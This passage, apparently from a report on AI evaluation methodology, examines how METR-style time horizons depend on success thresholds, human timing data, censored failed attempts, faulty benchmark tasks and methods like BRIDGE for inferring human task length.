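The 80% threshold also matters. The horizons below come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. They are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than any task in either group.

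| OpenAI's records | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam's claim that progress inside OpenAI is much slower than forecast is based on the 80% horizon between June and October, and the same records are far less discouraging at 50%. The gap to METR's results is also smaller at 50%, where Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is about seven times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

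The survey of workers gives even more contradictory results. Its pooled curve implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, far longer than METR measured for any model of the time. But the 80% horizon of the best models in the survey never exceeded about five minutes, compared with about 25 minutes for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Because the survey's curve is so flat, real work looks easier than the benchmark at the 50% threshold and harder at the 80% threshold.

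Time estimates could explain a large part of the remaining gaps. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to 10 times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, a tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. As Naam rightly says, this still wouldn't close them.

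**Task selection** can bias OpenAI's results in either direction. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained, while tasks at work often depend on other tasks. METR found that messier tasks are harder for AI at equal length. It also checked that people could complete all of its tasks, whereas researchers sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or impossible. If 10% of requests at every length were impossible, the October 80% horizon would be about a third of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than 30%. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but the right correction depends on how common they are. But researchers may also avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make OpenAI's agents look better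 than they are.

**Success criteria** can change a horizon more than either. For the same tasks and answers in the survey, the fitted 50% horizon is about 100 hours if an answer only has to be usable, 2.6 hours if it must match an average worker's, and a fifth of a second if it must be better than an average worker's. At OpenAI, an agent that needs one clarification from a researcher doesn't count as having succeeded unaided, even if a colleague would have asked the same question. METR's tasks come with instructions meant to make such questions unnecessary.

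Naam is right to warn against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of a real job that an agent can reliably finish. But his factors of 33 and 41 combine the added difficulty of real work with differences in whose time is counted, the threshold and the definition of success. Timing outside contractors on a sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks, and scoring their work by the same rules as the agents', would remove at least the differences in whose time is counted and how success is defined.

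## Using human completion data to check a benchmark's difficulty ratings

Timed human attempts can show whether a benchmark's difficulty ratings are right, but only if the evaluators keep the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Counting the failures in METR's data lengthens AI systems' time horizons by 28 to 47%, although it hardly changes how fast the horizons grow. Someone checking a benchmark can work in this order:

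1. Compare estimated times with measured times on tasks that have both.
2. Find out how much people's times differ on the same task.
3. Sort the failed attempts by cause.
4. List the tasks on which people or AI systems succeed much more or less often than on other tasks of the same length.
5. Inspect those tasks for unclear instructions and faulty scoring.
6. Repair or remove the faulty tasks, fit the success curves again, and report the results with and without the changes.

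### Comparing estimates with measured times

A fair test of expert estimates needs tasks whose lengths an expert estimated before anyone was timed on them. For an analysis of modelling choices published in March (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry found such tasks in METR's suite and treated the later baselines (timed human completions) as the true lengths. A typical error (one standard deviation) was a factor of about 2.9 for an expert's estimate and 2.2 for a single baseline. Averaging three baselines should lower the baseline error to a factor of about 1.6.

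These figures indicate how large a disagreement must be before it suggests a mistake. Suppose an expert rates a task at four hours and three baseliners take one hour on average. By a rough calculation, ordinary errors would produce at least a fourfold gap, in either direction, on more than a fifth of tasks, so the evaluator should switch to the measured time but needn't suspect a fault in the task. A tenfold gap would occur by chance on only about one task in 23, so it justifies a closer look.

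Some rating mistakes are obvious without timing anyone. For example, one HCAST task has an easy version with a longer rated time than its hard version. A program can search every task family for reversals like this.

Barry could compare experts' estimates with baselines only on tasks that somebody completed, and experts may judge the other tasks less accurately. His error model also assumes that the errors average out, so it would not account for a tendency to overestimate long tasks.

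METR's ratings are weakest for tasks of eight hours or more. It relies on estimates for 26 of these 31 tasks (84%), compared with about 20% of the shorter tasks and 29% of the whole suite.

Fixing this would be expensive. METR's human curve implies that about 30% of attempts succeed at eight hours, so three successes would take about ten attempts. Ten eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take 2,080 hours and cost $104,000 to $208,000 at METR's hourly rates, before bonuses. METR spent a little over $150,000 on all the baselines for its original study.

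### How much people's times differ

Given the spread Barry measured, the completion times of two people who both finish a task typically differ by a factor of about two, and for one pair in 20 they differ by a factor of at least almost nine. When the gap is wider than that, the evaluator should watch the recordings. One person may have guessed the answer or already known a tool that the other had to learn.

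If people's completion times for a task differ because only some of them have a particular skill, no single task length is right for everyone. The evaluator can name that skill in the difficulty rating and time only people who have it.

### The bias from timing only successes

A time limit makes the average time of successful attempts too short, and the bias grows with task length. The table shows this effect, assuming that people's times vary as much as Barry found and that everyone works until they finish or reach METR's eight-hour limit.

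| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 1.0 hour |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

The true time doubles five times from the top row to the bottom, but the recorded time doubles only about two and a half times. An AI system's success rate would therefore seem to fall about twice as much per doubling of recorded time as it does per doubling of true time. Timing only successful attempts can make long tasks look too short and also exaggerate how much length contributes to failure. METR's suite is less distorted than this example because most of its longest tasks have estimated times instead of human baselines.

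Survival analysis can correct the bias by treating failures as censored attempts. Suppose five people try a task. Two succeed, after two hours and four hours, and three stop at six hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successful times is the square root of 2 × 4, or about 2.8 hours. But only two of the five finished within six hours, so the group's median time must be longer than six hours.

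The simplest correction is an exponential model. It assumes that a person who is still working is as likely to finish in the next hour as in any earlier one. The rate that best fits the data is the number of successes divided by the total time that everybody spent:

rate = 2 / (2 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 6) = 1/12 per hour

median = ln(2) / rate = 0.693 × 12 = 8.3 hours

The estimate depends on how completion times are assumed to be distributed. If the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve with the spread that Barry measured, the same five attempts give a median of 6.6 hours. The estimate is also imprecise because only two attempts succeeded. The exponential model's 95% confidence interval runs from about two hours to 69 hours.

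### When a failure says nothing about time

The correction assumes that everyone would finish eventually, and that people who stop early would have had the same chance of finishing in a given additional time as people who continue. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on why each person failed.

| Why the attempt ended | What it shows | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out while the person was working | The task takes this person longer than the time spent | As a censored attempt |
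| The person left for a reason unrelated to the task | The same | As a censored attempt |
| The person was stuck and quit | The task probably takes this person much longer | As a censored attempt, though the corrected time will tend to be too short |
| The person submitted a wrong answer, thinking it was right | More time might not have helped | In the human success rate only |
| The person lacked a necessary skill | The task requires that skill | Leave it out of the time and record the requirement |
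| The scoring rejected correct work | The task is faulty | Repair the task and score the attempt again |

In the example, the three failures raise the estimated human time to 8.3 hours if the people ran out of time. If they lacked a skill that the task requires, they would never have finished, and 2.8 hours remains the best estimate for people who have the skill. An evaluator who didn't record why people failed can't tell which rating to use, even though the two differ by a factor of three.

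METR left out failed baselines because some people failed for irrelevant reasons, but those attempts can still be useful. If someone leaves after an hour because of a phone call, we know they needed more than an hour, and survival analysis handles such cases well. Quitting is a bigger problem when people decide based on how the work is going, as METR's bonuses encouraged them to do.

A low score on a RE-Bench task isn't a censored attempt, because the eight hours are a fixed budget.

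### Counting the failures in METR's data

The re-analysis that ErnestScribbler posted on LessWrong in November 2026 treats METR's human times as uncertain. It accounts for failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and tasks whose times were estimated because nobody completed them. Counting the failed attempts raised the estimated human times, so the same AI results gave horizons 28 to 47% longer. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

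It makes sense that the growth rate is so stable. If every human time were 40% too short, every horizon would also be 40% too short, and the ratio between an old system's horizon and a new one's would stay the same. Corrections that differ between systems also have little effect over a long period. On METR's newer suite, horizons doubled almost eight times between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raising GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 47% would add only a fifth of a doubling.

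AI wrote almost all of ErnestScribbler's code. The code is public, so others can check the results, and it is more important to check the exact percentages than the general result.

Barry's correction for random errors in human time has the opposite effect and would lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though the correction is very uncertain. He didn't account for failed baselines. If his correction and the one for failed baselines both apply in full, they could largely cancel out for the strongest systems, but nobody has yet fitted a model that includes both.

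### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler identifies a bias that could change the doubling time, but was unable to test for it. METR tried to match baseliners to tasks, so stronger people may have attempted the harder ones. Those tasks would then look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had attempted them.

For example, suppose that baseliners on one-minute tasks work at average speed, that baseliners on tasks that take an average person 16 hours are twice as fast as average, and that the advantage grows steadily in between. METR would record the longest tasks as taking eight hours, so its scale would lose one of its ten doublings. AI systems that appeared to double their time horizons every four months would actually be doubling them about every 3.6 months.

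An evaluator could test for this with a record of who made each attempt. Each completion time would then depend on two unknowns:

log(completion time) = task length − person's speed + chance variation

People who attempted both easy and hard tasks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those tasks, much as shared questions let an examiner compare two exams. METR's HCAST baseliners made about four attempts each, so some of them probably did both. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. For a new benchmark, evaluators could assign qualified people to tasks at random, so that those attempting easy and hard tasks don't differ systematically in ability.

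### Rating tasks too long to time

Checking difficulty ratings against human completion data is harder for longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and covers difficulty estimation and baselining in its first appendix and diagnostics for time horizons in its second. At METR's earlier rates, one attempt at a month-long task (167 working hours) would cost $8,350 to $16,700 before bonuses, and most people might fail.

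Evaluators will therefore depend heavily on estimates at these lengths. An estimate is more useful if the expert made it before seeing how AI systems did, because otherwise the AI results can influence the rating they are supposed to test. Evaluators can also time people on separate stages of a project and compare the total with the estimate for the whole. The total should usually be lower than the estimate because it leaves out the time needed to make the stages work together.

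### Tasks that don't fit their length

To find suspicious tasks, the evaluator subtracts the fitted curve's predicted success rate from the actual rate, separately for people and AI systems. Together, the two differences give a first idea of what to look for.

| | People succeed about as expected | People fail more than expected |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems succeed more than expected** | The rated time may be too long, or the systems may have seen the answer in training | The task may require knowledge that AI systems have and most people lack |
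| **AI systems fail more than expected** | The systems may lack a skill that people take for granted, or a technical fault may block them | The instructions or scoring may be faulty, or the task may be unusually hard |

The comparison for people is weak when only three have tried each task. On METR's human curve, people should succeed in 74% of attempts at a 15-minute task, so all three would fail by chance less than 2% of the time. On an eight-hour task, all three would fail about a third of the time, so that result wouldn't be suspicious.

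Moss found that even sound tasks of equal length differ a lot in how difficult they are for AI. An evaluator who flags every task more than two standard deviations from the average for its length will flag about ten of METR's 228 tasks by chance.

The evaluator should therefore remove a task only after finding something wrong with it. Dropping every task more than two standard deviations from the trend would raise METR's original R² from about 0.80 to about 0.84, even if none of those tasks was faulty. The link between length and difficulty would look stronger only because the evaluator had deleted the exceptions. To prevent this, inspectors shouldn't know how the AI systems did, and they should check some ordinary tasks along with the suspicious ones.

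### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

If difficulty is judged by AI results alone, a problem with faulty tests can look hard even when it isn't. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by, for example, requiring a function name that the problem description never mentions.

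The benchmark's human times couldn't reveal the fault because annotators only estimated how long a fix would take and didn't have to write one that passed the tests. Timed attempts would probably have exposed many of the faulty tests, since a skilled engineer's correct fix would have failed them too. Reviewers could then have compared the fix with the test result to see which was wrong.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the audit doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full set, though the 362 problems outside the audit may also have faults, such as tests that accept wrong solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes hard problems look easy when a model has memorized the answers.

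### Fitting the curves again

Faulty tasks can make length look more important or less important, depending on whether they are short or long. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 80% of sound 30-minute tasks and 50% of sound two-hour tasks, which gives a slope of 0.69 log-odds per doubling of task length.

| Share of tasks that nobody can pass | Success at 30 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
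| None | 80% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% at both lengths | 64% | 40% | 0.49 |
| 5% at 30 minutes, 30% at 2 hours | 76% | 35% | 0.89 |

Faults flatten the slope if they are equally common at every task length, and steepen it if they are more common in long tasks. The second pattern may well occur in software, where bigger jobs involve more decisions that the task writer can forget to mention. In both cases, the evaluator would recover the original slope of 0.69 by repairing or removing the faulty tasks.

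Refitting also shows how much a result depends on a few ratings. Barry lowered every human time above eight hours to eight, and recent systems' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. Some horizons were still longer than eight hours, so gross overestimates of human times on the longest tasks can't be the main reason they were so long. When he left out the public tasks, most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, compared with the 40% drop for Claude Opus 4.6. When one system's horizon changes much more than the others', a few tasks usually need checking.

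### Inferring human time from AI results

*BRIDGE*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at the Mila institute in Quebec and elsewhere, proposes rating tasks without timing anyone. It uses item response theory to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, based on which models solved it, then converts that difficulty into minutes.

The researchers pooled AI results on METR's original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (hacking challenges). They then fitted a straight line to METR's tasks:

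log(human time) = slope × AI difficulty + constant

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The estimated human time for a task three units harder than a typical ten-minute task is therefore 10 × 2.26³ minutes, or almost two hours. The researchers apply the same relationship to tasks from the other benchmarks.

The line's R² on METR's tasks is 0.81, about the same as Kwa and colleagues found for average success rates. It is high partly because the tasks again vary widely in length. By a rough calculation, predicted times are still typically off by a factor of more than four. Experts' estimates seem more accurate, and are typically off by a factor of 2.9.

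*BRIDGE* reports that its predicted times align well with the available human times and with qualitative expectations on benchmarks that weren't used to fit the line. These tests are easy to pass. SWE-bench Verified's times come in four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. A prediction can be wrong by a factor of almost four and still fall in the right range. If half the tasks are in one range, a method that always guesses that range will be right half the time.

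Cybench has completion times from real competitions, but they come from the first team to solve each challenge. The researchers also left out every challenge that no model solved, which excludes any that people solved quickly but models couldn't. Those would be the clearest evidence against the method.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. AI ability on the item response scale and the logarithm of METR's time horizon both grow steadily over time, so each should be a straight-line function of the other. But this concerns how AI systems improve on average, and two tasks that each take people an hour can still differ greatly in difficulty for AI. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, no method can reliably recover a task's length from AI results.

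*BRIDGE* can't independently confirm that length tracks difficulty, because it assumes this when it converts difficulty into minutes. For example, it would assign a long human time to closing the moving advertisement in OSWorld 2.0, although a person can do that in seconds. *BRIDGE* presents its estimate that horizons double about every six months as independent support for METR's trend. The AI results from other benchmarks are partly independent evidence of steady AI improvement, but the conversion of that improvement into minutes is based on METR's own human times.

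Comparing the method's predictions with timed attempts on new tasks would test it properly, especially if the tasks were of similar length and included some that every model fails. Until then, the method is more useful for finding suspicious ratings. For example, if a faulty test makes a ten-minute fix look three units harder than it is, the predicted time will be almost two hours. If an engineer then writes a correct fix in ten minutes, the evaluator can tell from the gap that the task needs inspecting.
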